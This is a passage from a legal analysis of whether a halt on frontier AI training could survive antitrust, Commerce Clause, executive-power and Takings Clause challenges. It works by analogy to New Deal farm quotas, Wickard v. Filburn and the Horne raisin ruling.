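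The percentages that growers had to pool would therefore have a good chance of surviving an antitrust challenge. The committee's later decisions, such as when to sell pooled raisins and whether to refuse to supply a packer, would be more vulnerable. If growers on the committee had cut off a competitor and no official had reviewed the decision, it would look much more like the dentists' letters. A court would also ask whether the state commissioners were in the raisin business.

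### Why a federal command works differently

The state-action tests protect state policies from a federal statute. When Congress imposes a limit, both the limit and the Sherman Act are federal law, and courts have to decide how the two apply together.

Congress can settle whether antitrust law applies by writing an exemption. In 2015 it exempted companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses a draft bill that would similarly protect the exchange of information or assistance to reduce risks from frontier models. A promise to stop training is not obviously "information or assistance", so a bill meant to protect a pause should mention such promises explicitly.

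Congress can also give partial protection. A 1993 law requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit claims against them to actual rather than triple damages. But the law excludes agreements restricting the marketing or distribution of a member's products. Felstead therefore doubts that it covers a development pause and suggests a narrow, time-limited exception for one.

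If Congress includes no exemption, a regulatory statute can still displace antitrust law where the two conflict. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten leading investment banks of conspiring to inflate the cost of newly issued technology shares. The Supreme Court dismissed their antitrust claims, even on the assumption that securities regulators would also have disapproved of the conduct. It considered four things:

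- whether the conduct was central to the market that securities law regulates
- whether the regulator had authority over it
- whether the regulator used that authority
- whether applying both bodies of law risked conflicting requirements.

The risk of conflict was serious because banks may lawfully cooperate in selling new shares, and permitted conduct is hard to distinguish from forbidden conduct. Different juries might reach different verdicts on similar conduct, which would discourage useful cooperation. The ruling is less helpful to an industry with no specialised regulator. Courts are also generally reluctant to find that one statute implicitly repeals another, so frontier developers could not rely on a vague AI safety law to protect an agreement among themselves.

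### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Federal law already provides a way to approve some agreements between competitors. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President or a delegated official can sponsor a voluntary agreement after finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The government runs the meetings at which companies develop the agreement. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

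A company that takes part in a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act gets a defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims, including claims under state law. It has to prove that it followed the Act and the terms of the agreement. It loses the defence if the other side shows that the company acted to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

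This is probably the closest existing mechanism to the waiver that Amodei requested in September 2026. It could cover discussions about dangerous models if the government made the national-defence finding. An agreement to stop training would be harder to justify, because the Act exists mainly to secure supplies and a challenger would argue that a pause does the opposite. Developers could also refuse to join the agreement.

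### Three ways to halt AI training

If Congress prohibited training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, a developer that stopped at the limit would be obeying the law. The statute would prevail over the Sherman Act in any conflict because it would be later and more specific. An express antitrust exemption would still be useful, because it could get a private lawsuit dismissed sooner. A state legislature could impose the same limit, and *Parker* would protect it from antitrust claims but not from constitutional objections.

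A state board staffed by AI companies would have much weaker protection. Suppose employees of frontier developers held five of its seven seats and the board set a ceiling that took effect unless the governor objected within 30 days. *Ticor* suggests that the governor's silence would not count as supervision. The board might also be tempted to order smaller competitors to stop training while its members kept selling existing models, much as the dentists used their official letterhead to tell cheaper rivals to stop whitening teeth.

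Alito was right that states need specialists to regulate technical fields. A state could let company engineers advise while independent officials choose the ceiling and explain their choice. It should be careful about board members on leave from AI companies, because someone who still owns shares and expects to return might still count as active in the market. Alito asked a similar question about dentists.

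Informal official approval would offer the least protection. Two officials' remarks from 2026, for example, would not give a company a defence. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI. Three weeks later Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but also wanted to prevent unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

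A business review letter is more useful. In it, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department issued several during the pandemic to companies cooperating on protective equipment and medicines. ProMarket notes that such a letter makes federal enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out. Customers and states could still sue.

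### Can obeying a mandate be a conspiracy?

Felstead's 2025 paper compares four kinds of pause that two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed. In the first, a company pauses alone. In the second, companies sign an agreement to pause. In the third, each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, which can still look like a joint restriction because the other companies must stop when one fails a test. The fourth is a pause that the law requires. The paper concludes that obeying such a law would not violate antitrust law, and Felstead later said this was because obedience is not a conspiracy.

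The Supreme Court's *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986) supports this view. Landlords argued that the city's rent ceilings amounted to price fixing. The Court disagreed because the city had imposed the ceilings by itself, and landlords who obeyed them had not agreed on anything. Section 1 does not apply without an agreement, so this reasoning does not depend on state-action immunity.

But a mandate can enforce a private decision. New York once required liquor stores to charge at least 12 per cent more than the bottle price their wholesalers posted, and it suspended one store's licence for ten days for charging less. State officials argued that the law did not compel anyone to act together, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. In *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), the Supreme Court struck the law down because wholesalers could control retail prices through the figures they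 posted and the state did not review the resulting prices.

Felstead is therefore right about a mandate whose limits the government sets. The argument would not apply to a law that simply made every developer obey limits that the largest AI companies chose, unless Congress clearly authorised that arrangement or a state met the *Midcal* test.

The mandate also protects only the conduct it requires. Suppose the law banned training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and four developers agreed to stay below 10<sup>26</sup>. Their agreement would be a private output limit, whatever its safety benefits, because it would stop them from training models between those two figures, which the law allows.

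An agreement to stay paused for six months after the law expired would have the same problem, as did the gasoline purchases that continued after the Recovery Act ended.

Unclear rules would create subtler risks. Developers might disagree, for example, about whether further training of an existing model counts toward the ceiling. If they jointly adopted the strictest reading, a plaintiff could claim that they had agreed to limit training more than the law required. They would be safer asking the regulator for a binding answer and reporting their compute to it instead of to one another.

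Felstead had in mind a statute that requires a halt when a model shows a dangerous capability. Such a statute needs particular care, because someone has to decide whether a model has shown that capability. If the companies decided this together, they would be agreeing on when to stop, even though the statute required them to stop.

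## Federal power to impose production quotas, from Wickard v. Filburn onward

A training halt imposed by Congress would prevail over the Sherman Act, but Congress would still need a constitutional power to impose it. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not limit farm production even by paying willing farmers. In 1942 it let Congress penalise an Ohio farmer for growing wheat that might never leave his farm.

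### Paying farmers to plant less

The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 let the federal government pay farmers who agreed by contract to grow less. A tax on processors, such as cotton mills, financed the payments. William Butler and others acting for Hoosac Mills, a cotton processor, challenged the tax.

In *United States v. Butler* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three. The government had relied on Congress's power to tax and spend for the general welfare, not on the Commerce Clause. Justice Owen Roberts agreed that this power extends beyond the subjects Congress can regulate directly, but he held that Congress was using it to control farm production, which only the states could do. He called the payments "coercion by economic pressure", because a cotton grower who refused them would have to compete with growers who accepted. In his view, even truly voluntary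 contracts would have been invalid, because Congress could not pay farmers to do what it had no power to require.

Roberts warned that, under the government's argument, Congress could pay every shoe manufacturer to make fewer shoes if the country had too many. *Butler* seemed to rule out such compensated production limits for any industry whose production counted as local.

### Tobacco quotas at the auction warehouse

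Congress passed a second Agricultural Adjustment Act in February 1938. The act funded the subsidies from general revenue and used marketing quotas, which limited how much of a crop a farmer could sell without a penalty.

For tobacco, the Secretary of Agriculture checked each November whether the national supply exceeded a level defined in the Act. If it did, a national quota took effect the following July, unless more than a third of growers opposed it in a referendum. Officials divided the quota among the states, largely according to past production, and local committees of farmers divided each state's share among farms. A farmer who thought his share was too small could appeal to a review committee and then to a court.

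Auction warehouses collected the penalty. A warehouse that sold tobacco above a farm's quota owed the government half the market price of the excess and could deduct that amount from the grower's payment. If a farm with a quota of 5,000 pounds sold 6,000 at 20 cents a pound, the extra 1,000 pounds would bring in $200, and the grower would keep $100 of it after the deduction.

Growers in Georgia and Florida sued, but the Court upheld the quotas in *Mulford v. Smith* (1939). Justice Roberts, who had also written the *Butler* opinion, reasoned that the Act regulated tobacco "at the throat", where it entered interstate commerce, and did not limit planting. Out-of-state buyers took nearly all the tobacco sold at Georgia's auctions. Since Congress could ban a product from interstate commerce altogether, he wrote, it could also limit the amount, whatever its motive. The Court also rejected the growers'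 claim of improper delegation because the Act, unlike the hot-oil provision in *Panama Refining*, specified how officials were to set and divide the quota.

The distinction between growing and selling is thin, because a farmer who will lose half the price of any extra tobacco has a strong reason not to plant it. These growers never had that choice, because they had begun preparing their seed beds in December 1937, before the Act existed, and learned their quotas only a few days before the auctions opened. The Court replied that the penalty applied to later sales and that growers could store the excess for another year, even though these growers had no facilities to store it.

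### Filburn's 239 bushels

In 1941 the Supreme Court let Congress regulate the production of goods intended for interstate commerce. The next year it considered whether Congress could also regulate wheat that a farmer might use entirely at home.

Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry in Montgomery County, Ohio. He usually sold part of his wheat, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour and kept the rest for seed. *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) records that his wheat allotment for the 1941 crop was 11.1 acres. He sowed 23 acres and harvested 239 bushels from the 11.9 excess acres. The penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11 in total. He could have avoided it by storing the excess wheat or delivering it to the government, but he did neither.

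The limit on Filburn came from a national quota, which the Act required whenever the total supply of wheat would exceed a normal year's domestic use and exports by more than 35 per cent. As with tobacco, growers could block the quota if more than a third of those voting opposed it. In the referendum of May 31, 1941, 81 per cent voted in favour.

Five days before the vote, Congress had raised the penalty from 15 cents to 49. Filburn had planted his crop the previous autumn, and a lower court refused to let the government collect the higher amount. It also held that the Secretary of Agriculture had tainted the referendum by promoting the quota on the radio without mentioning the increase. The Supreme Court called that holding "manifest error". Nobody had shown that the speech misled any voter, and the Court doubted that many farmers had heard it, because it aired at 11:30 on a May morning,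 during working hours.

The Court also found that the higher penalty was not retroactive, because it became due only when a farmer threshed the wheat. Filburn could have cut the excess as hay and fed it to his animals without paying anything.

### How small amounts add up

Filburn argued mainly that growing wheat for his own use was a local activity outside the Commerce Clause. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that Congress can regulate even a local activity if it has a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce. He abandoned the older tests based on whether an activity was "production" or whether its effect was "indirect".

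Farmers who used homegrown wheat bought less from others, and if prices rose, they might sell that wheat instead, which would hold the price down. The amount they used at home varied by more than 20 per cent of average national production, while demand for food and seed was fairly steady.

One farmer's 239 bushels made no noticeable difference, but 100,000 farmers doing the same would add nearly 24 million bushels. Jackson therefore considered Filburn's wheat together with that of "many others similarly situated". Without this aggregation argument, each small producer could claim an exemption because its own output was too small to matter, and the exemptions together could defeat the quota.

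Filburn also argued that the Act unfairly made farmers like him buy wheat to support specialised growers. Jackson left that conflict to Congress and noted that Filburn benefited from the program too. Farmers who took part received about $1.16 a bushel in 1941, when the world price was 40 cents. A farmer with Filburn's allotment and normal yield would harvest about 223 bushels within the limit, and would earn about $170 more by selling them all at the higher price. That is more than Filburn's penalty, but a farmer who fed all his wheat to his own animals would not receive it.

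### Where the commerce power stops

Aggregation is hard to limit because almost anything people do affects some market if enough of them do it. The Court set a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which struck down a federal ban on possessing guns near schools, and applied it again in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), which struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence. Neither law regulated an economic activity, so Congress could not rely on the combined economic effects of many separate acts to justify either one.

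The Court followed the wheat precedent in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Two California women argued that federal drug law could not stop them from using homegrown marijuana as medicine, which California allowed. Federal agents had destroyed one woman's six plants. The Court ruled against the women because some homegrown marijuana could end up in the national market, as Filburn's wheat could have. Congress needed only a rational basis for believing there was a substantial effect on that market, not proof of one.

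The federal drug law at issue in *Raich* also sets production quotas for legal manufacturers of controlled drugs. Those quotas limit supply mainly because the drugs are dangerous, whereas the wheat quotas were meant to raise the price of wheat.

Chief Justice John Roberts described another limit in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a challenge to the law that required most Americans to have health insurance. He concluded that the Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate people already engaged in an activity, but not compel others to begin one. He noted that Filburn was "at least actively engaged in the production of wheat". No other justice joined this part of his opinion, but four dissenters reached the same conclusion. The Court upheld the insurance requirement only because a different majority treated its penalty as a tax.

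The distinction is open to criticism on economic grounds, since refusing to buy insurance can affect prices as much as growing wheat. But it gives Congress a fairly clear rule to follow when drafting laws.

### Why Congress could forbid large training runs

A law against training above a stated number of FLOP would prohibit something developers are doing or plan to do. Developers buy chips, rent data centres and hire engineers in national markets, and they sell access to the finished models nationally. Training models is therefore much closer to growing wheat than to carrying a gun near a school. *Mulford* alone would support only a limit on selling access to models, but *Wickard* and *Raich* also support a limit on production.

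A developer that promised to use a new model only inside the company would be in much the same position as Filburn. The model can replace services that the company would otherwise buy, and the company could later decide to sell access. The same reasoning would cover a university that trained a large model and gave it away, especially if exempting such projects would undermine the limit.

A challenger's best reply seems weak. It is that the case should follow *Lopez* because the government would be worried about catastrophe rather than commerce. The problem in *Lopez* was that possessing a gun is not an economic activity, whatever harm it may cause. A large commercial training run is an economic activity even if the government restricts it for safety reasons, and Congress already regulates dangerous drugs under the Commerce Clause.

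Congress would have less power to compel AI work. Under Roberts's reasoning in *NFIB*, it could not use the Commerce Clause to order a company with no AI business to start building safer models. It could probably require a developer that chooses to train models to pay for safety tests, because that would be a condition on an existing activity. Congress could not order state governments to run the inspections, but it could offer them money to help.

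Other parts of the Constitution still apply. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers model algorithms but not weights, the numbers that training produces. It also treats government classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before anyone hears or reads it. A compute limit would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research because it would restrict the use of machines and leave researchers free to share ideas.

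### Congress's power is not the President's

The President cannot use the commerce power without authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. A President who wanted to halt AI training would therefore need a statute, and an old, broadly worded one might not be enough.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they let the executive branch claim a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court has used it to reject a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and a plan to cancel $430 billion in student loans.

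On February 20, 2026, the Court considered emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and taxed imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President "regulate" importation during certain emergencies. The government had collected more than $200 billion by the time the tariffs ended, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

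The Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The majority pointed out that the Act lists many specific powers but never mentions duties, and that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax.

Only three justices, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They rejected an exception for emergencies, and Roberts wrote, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The Regulatory Review therefore describes the doctrine as more tenuous after the ruling.

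That may be right about the doctrine, but it does little to help a President who wants to halt AI training. All six justices in the majority refused to find a major power in general wording, despite disagreeing about the method. Unlike a tariff, a halt would not use Congress's power to tax, which Roberts considered especially important, and this difference could help the President. But the halt's economic effects would still give a court good reason to look for clear authority.

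### Could an existing statute support a halt?

IEEPA seems to support a training halt better than it supported tariffs, because it expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" some transactions and uses of property. But a foreign country or citizen must have an interest in the property, and the emergency must concern a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American company training a model in its own American data centre does not easily meet these conditions. Officials might cite foreign investors as the foreign interest, but such an order would not cover companies without them.

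The Defense Production Act lets the President make companies give priority to defence orders and direct how they allocate materials and facilities. An official could argue for moving computing capacity from frontier training to military work. Such an order might delay some training runs, but this argument would not easily justify banning runs that use spare capacity. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that Congress designed these powers with "steel mills and tank factories" in mind. President Biden used the Act to require reports on AI training, in an order since rescinded, but requiring reports is a much smaller step than stopping training. The Act's last extension before early 2026 ran only through September, so an order now would also depend on a renewal.

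Export controls have had more practical effect. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting particular products. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, reports that the administration used export controls against Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a broad launch in July. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes a voluntary arrangement that the administration had meanwhile set up for government access to certain models 30 days before release.

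These measures concerned the release or export of models. They show that the government can put considerable pressure on a developer without a new law, but they do not establish a power to stop training inside the United States. Companies may refuse a request, unlike a mandate, so if several agreed among themselves to comply, they could face the antitrust problem that the gasoline buyers faced in *Socony-Vacuum*.

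Legal researchers disagree somewhat about the existing statutes. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, listed the Defense Production Act, export controls and IEEPA among the most promising sources of authority for AI oversight. Lawfare later dismissed IEEPA as a basis for compulsory vetting of models. But Bullock and colleagues were discussing partial measures, and thought a robust system of tracking and licensing "would almost certainly require new legislation". A nationwide halt would be even more likely to need a new statute.

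### Why growers voted for quotas

Farm quotas had strong support from the farmers they restricted. Growers limited their output in return for a higher price, backed by federal loans. The government also exempted small farms, including those with 15 acres of wheat or less under the 1941 rules, and gave local farmers a role in dividing the quota. Consumers paid more for food but could not vote in the referendum on quotas.

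Because a quota needed two-thirds approval, the government had evidence that it had wide support among growers. Once approved, the quota also bound the minority who might otherwise have expanded production. But by May 1963 support had fallen among wheat growers, and only about 48 per cent of those voting approved a new program of compulsory quotas. Congress replaced it the next year with a voluntary one.

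It is less clear what developers would gain from a training halt. The government would not guarantee anyone a price, and a company about to overtake its rivals could lose its best chance to do so. The Constitution also does not require Congress to ask for the industry's consent, and a vote limited to frontier developers would exclude most of the people the halt was meant to protect.

### Buying out the quota holders

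Tobacco and peanut quotas, created to help farmers, lasted into the twenty-first century. By then quotas were valuable assets, and many owners had stopped farming and were renting theirs to active growers, which raised the growers' costs.

Congress ended the peanut quotas in 2002 and paid holders 11 cents a pound each year for five years, or $55,000 in all for a 100,000-pound quota. In 2004 it ended the tobacco quotas, paying owners a total of $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound over ten years. Tobacco manufacturers and importers financed the tobacco payments, which came to roughly $10 billion.

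The payments made it politically easier to end the programs, because people had bought land and borrowed money expecting the quotas to continue. Whether the Constitution requires compensation when the government limits production is a separate question.

Congress could avoid creating a similar group of owners in AI by applying the same compute ceiling to everyone. If it instead gave existing developers permanent, tradable rights to train large models, those rights could become valuable, and their owners would have a reason to oppose any change that made them worth less.

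## Federal marketing orders, the Horne ruling and compensation for a production limit

Congress paid tobacco and peanut growers when it ended their quotas. The Fifth Amendment sometimes requires payment, because it forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this clause to a federal program that held back raisins. The ruling makes it expensive for a government to limit supply by seizing part of a crop, but it is much more lenient toward ordinary limits on sales or production.

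### How the raisin order worked

The program was a marketing order under the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937. Once the Secretary of Agriculture and the growers approve an order, it binds the whole industry in its area, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Federal Marketing Orders and Agreements*. An order can set up a reserve pool for surplus crops. Its legal duties apply to handlers, the firms that pack and sell the crop. Under the U.S. Code, an order can regulate only handling that is in interstate or foreign commerce or directly affects it.

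The procedure is slow. To amend the raisin order, officials held a hearing in May 2016, published a recommended decision a year later, invited written objections and then polled the growers. Each amendment needed the support of two-thirds of those voting, or of voters who grew two-thirds of the raisins. The changes took effect in November 2018, as USDA's *Raisins Produced From Grapes Grown in California* (2018) records. (USDA is the U.S. Department of Agriculture.)

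California's raisin industry has been under a federal marketing order since 1949. Growers held 35 of the 47 seats on the committee that ran it, and packers held most of the others. USDA's *Raisins Produced From Grapes Grown in California* (2017) describes how the growers' seats were allocated according to production. Independent growers, who produced about 46 per cent of the crop, had 16 seats, and members of the Sun-Maid cooperative, who produced 28 per cent, had ten. The committee recommended how much of each crop to reserve, but only USDA could make the percentage binding.

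USDA's *Raisins Produced From Grapes Grown in California* (2004) shows the calculation for the main variety in the 2003–04 season:

| | Tons |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent of the previous year's shipments | 267,458 |
| Minus raisins left over from earlier crops | −116,465 |
| Plus the stock wanted at the end of the season | +60,000 |
| Plus a minimum amount for a minor variety | +500 |
| Demand for the new crop | 211,493 |

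The committee expected a crop of 304,072 tons. Demand was about 70 per cent of that, so packers could freely sell 70 per cent of the raisins they received and had to reserve the other 30 per cent.

A packer normally paid the grower only for the free raisins and set the rest aside for the committee, which then owned them. The committee could sell these reserve raisins to exporters, federal agencies or foreign governments, give them to charity, or release them to growers who agreed to produce less. It could also sell some back to packers for ordinary use. In early 2004, packers bought all 61,026 tons the committee offered them for this purpose.

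Most of the money from the reserve subsidised exports. USDA argued that foreign buyers were more sensitive to price than Americans, so charging them less would sell more raisins and increase growers' total income. Growers shared whatever remained after the subsidies and the committee's expenses.

The reserve did not keep prices steady when crops were large, though prices might have fallen further without it. In 1998–99 growers delivered 240,469 tons, with no limit on sales, and earned $1,290 a ton. In 2002–03 they delivered 388,010 tons, and even with 47 per cent of the crop in reserve they had earned only about $395 a ton when USDA reported the figures.

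### The Hornes refuse

Marvin and Laura Horne and their family grew raisins in California. They also packed their own raisins and those of other growers, whom they paid for the whole crop. In 2002 they refused to set any raisins aside. The government sent trucks to their plant, and the Hornes turned them away. USDA then fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

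The Hornes argued that the order did not cover them because they were growers, but USDA and a federal trial court classed them as handlers. They also argued that the reserve took their property without compensation. The Ninth Circuit held that this claim belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in June 2013. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Horne v. Department of Agriculture* explains that the 1937 Act has its own system for challenging marketing orders, which replaces the usual route. Because USDA had fined the Hornes as handlers, they could also raise their constitutional defence as handlers (U.S. Supreme Court, 2013). They did not have to pay the fine first, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*.

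The Ninth Circuit then rejected the defence on the merits. It reasoned that the Constitution protects movable goods less strongly than land, that the Hornes kept a right to any net proceeds, and that they could avoid the reserve by planting another crop.

### Why taking the raisins required payment

On June 22, 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes. Eight justices agreed that the reserve was a taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home", because the Takings Clause does not distinguish between kinds of property. He traced the protection of crops back to Magna Carta.

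Roberts called the reserve "a clear physical taking" because packers had to set aside actual raisins and the committee got legal title to them. When the government appropriates property, courts do not weigh the owner's loss against the public benefit. The reserve was still a taking even though growers might later receive proceeds from it, but any money they received would count toward the compensation. The proceeds were less than the cost of growing the crop in one of the two disputed years, and there were none in the other, when the reserve was 30 per cent.

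The government also argued that growers accepted the reserve in return for access to a regulated market. It relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court had let the government require pesticide makers to disclose data in exchange for permission to sell their products. Roberts replied that selling raisins, unlike selling hazardous chemicals, is an ordinary use of one's own property, so the government could not treat permission to sell them as a special benefit. He also rejected the suggestion that growers could turn their grapes into wine instead, writing that this option was probably not much comfort to them.

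Justice Clarence Thomas joined the opinion but, according to Morrison (2015) in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, doubted that the taking was valid at all. Thomas thought the Constitution originally let the government take property only if it used the property or gave the public a right to use it, so payment alone might not have made the reserve constitutional.

### How much did the government owe?

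The justices disagreed more sharply about compensation. Roberts and four others applied the usual measure, market value at the time of the taking. The government had already calculated that value when it set the fine, so the Court cancelled the fine and the penalty.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, wanted to send the case back. Holding raisins off the market was meant to raise the price of the rest, and Breyer cited land cases in which courts had deducted this kind of benefit from the owner's compensation. For example, when a city takes part of a plot for a road and the road makes the remainder more valuable, the owner can receive less compensation.

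Suppose a grower has 100 tons of raisins, which would sell for $600 a ton without a reserve and bring in $60,000. The committee takes 30 tons, and the price rises to $900 a ton. The other 70 tons bring in $63,000, so the grower is $3,000 better off. The government still owes $27,000 for the 30 tons under the majority's rule, but would owe nothing under the approach the government proposed. If the price had risen only to $700, the grower would have earned $49,000 and been $11,000 worse off.

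Breyer's method measures the grower's actual loss better. It also accounts for the Hornes having sold all their raisins at a price that other growers' reserves helped to support. However, nobody can observe what the price would have been without a reserve. USDA had an economic model for estimating it, but the result would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

### The dissent, and the line between seizing and limiting

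Justice Sonia Sotomayor was the only justice who found no physical taking. She reasoned that the strict rule applied only when the government destroyed every property right in a thing, and that growers still had a right to the net proceeds. The government had told the Court that growers received net proceeds in 42 of the 49 years when a reserve operated.

She also noted that the Hornes had conceded, and the majority had accepted, that a cap on how many raisins they could sell would not automatically be a taking. The government could therefore replace the reserve with a quota and leave growers with no return on the surplus. "I have trouble understanding why anyone would prefer that," she wrote.

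Roberts acknowledged that seizing raisins and limiting production might cost a grower the same amount, but he said the Constitution is concerned with "means as well as ends". His answer is formal, and Sotomayor was right that it can produce odd results. The two still differ in practice, because a grower under a quota keeps the surplus and can store it, eat it, feed it to animals or look for a permitted buyer.

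*Parker* did not decide whether the pools in the 1940 California program took growers' property. A court applying this rule today would probably find a physical taking if the committee owned the pooled raisins and was not merely a selling agent.

However, California might have owed growers fairly little. The advance in the stabilisation pool matched the market price of about $55 a ton, and only the surplus pool paid less. A grower who delivered 100 tons would have received $27.50 less than the market price for each of the 20 surplus tons, a loss of $550 minus anything the pools paid out later.

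### The volume controls that survive

The Horne ruling ended the use of raisin reserves, which the industry no longer needed much. The raisin committee had not used a reserve since 2010. Vineyards had shrunk from 280,000 acres in 2000–01 to 190,000 in 2014–15, and a witness at the 2016 hearing expected supply to stay closer to demand. On July 16, 2015, less than a month after the ruling, USDA told the committee that it would not authorise a reserve for the foreseeable future. More than 90 per cent of the growers who voted approved removing the reserve powers from the order, and the rest of the order continued.

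Other crops still have limits. For tart cherries, USDA's *Tart Cherries Grown in the States of Michigan, et al* (2024) set the restricted share of the 2023–24 crop at 6 per cent. Handlers must store restricted cherries or use them for approved purposes such as exports, new products and charity. Handlers keep title to the cherries they store, which gives the government a much better defence than it had for the raisins.

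The restricted share for the next cherry crop was 19 per cent. USDA (2025) proposed it in November 2025, and the final rule took effect on September 28, 2026 (Learn Laws, *Federal Rule Establishes 2024-2025 Tart Cherry Free and Restricted Percentages*, 2026), 15 months after the crop year ended. Growers and processors nevertheless voted in 2026 to keep the order (Ohlemeier, *U.S. Tart Cherry Growers and Processors Vote to Continue Federal Marketing Order*, 2026).

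Spearmint oil has a sales quota. For 2025–26, USDA (2026) let handlers buy 35 per cent of each producer's allotment base for Scotch oil and 39 per cent for Native oil. A producer with a base of 10,000 pounds of Scotch oil could sell 3,500 pounds under that year's allotment. In July USDA proposed raising the limits for the following year to 42 per cent for Scotch oil and 43 per cent for Native oil.

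Cranberry regulators have tried both methods. The Cranberry Marketing Committee (2018) told handlers to withhold 15 per cent of the 2017 crop, with exemptions for small handlers and those with no fruit left at the end of the year. For 2018–19, *Marketable quantity and allotment percentage for the 2018-19 crop year* in the Code of Federal Regulations instead set growers' allotment at 75 per cent.

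### Would a training halt require compensation?

A law that stopped large training runs would leave developers owning their chips, buildings and models, so *Horne*'s strict rule would not apply. A court would instead use the more flexible test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court found no taking because the owner could still run the station profitably and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

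Under *Penn Central*, courts consider the rule's economic effect on the owner, how far it upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. They look at the property as a whole, so a developer could not treat the right to train large models as a separate piece of property and argue that a halt had destroyed all of it.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) applied similar reasoning to time. An agency had banned building on land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land for that period. The Court held instead that *Penn Central* was the right test for a temporary ban, though it suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

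Consider a data centre whose chips will last five years and that its owner expects to earn $4 billion a year. During a halt, the owner might use the chips to run existing models for customers, at three-quarters of the usual revenue, or might find no other use for them. These are the shares of the expected $20 billion that the owner would lose:

| | One-year halt | 32-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips run existing models | 5% | 13% |
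| Chips stand idle | 20% | 53% |

Even the largest of these losses would not guarantee compensation. *Penn Central* cited earlier cases in which owners received nothing although regulation had reduced the value of their land by 75 per cent or more. But unlike the Tahoe landowners, whose land could recover its value once the ban ended, a data centre owner could argue that the loss is permanent because chips become obsolete while they stand idle.

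The owner's expectations would depend partly on when it invested. A company that ordered chips after September 2026, when the leaders of the main AI developers called for a slowdown, would have trouble claiming that a halt was unforeseeable. *Horne* also repeated an earlier warning that new regulation can make movable property "economically worthless", which applies more clearly to chips than to the buildings that house them.

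The character of a halt would favour the government if the law covered all developers and aimed to prevent serious harm. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is a close precedent. In 1942, during the war, the federal government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more essential work. The Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines.

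A temporary halt that applied to every developer would therefore probably not require the government to pay compensation, especially if developers could use their data centres for other work. A developer's claim for compensation would be stronger if the halt lasted for years, singled out one company or left specialised equipment with no use. Even a successful claim would normally win the developer money rather than permission to resume training.

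### Handing over chips or model weights

If the government ordered a developer to surrender its chips, it would have to pay their market value, as it would for a car or a crop of raisins. It could also have to pay if it left the chips in place but used them for its own research during a halt. Taking over their computing time is much closer to the raisin reserve than requiring the developer to keep them idle, which limits how it can use them.

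Model weights are harder to classify because the government could take a copy and leave the developer with the original. *Horne* quoted an old ruling that the government cannot use a patented invention without paying, and *Monsanto* recognised trade secrets as property. A developer would have a good claim if officials used secret weights for their own purposes or published them, since either could destroy much of the weights' commercial value.

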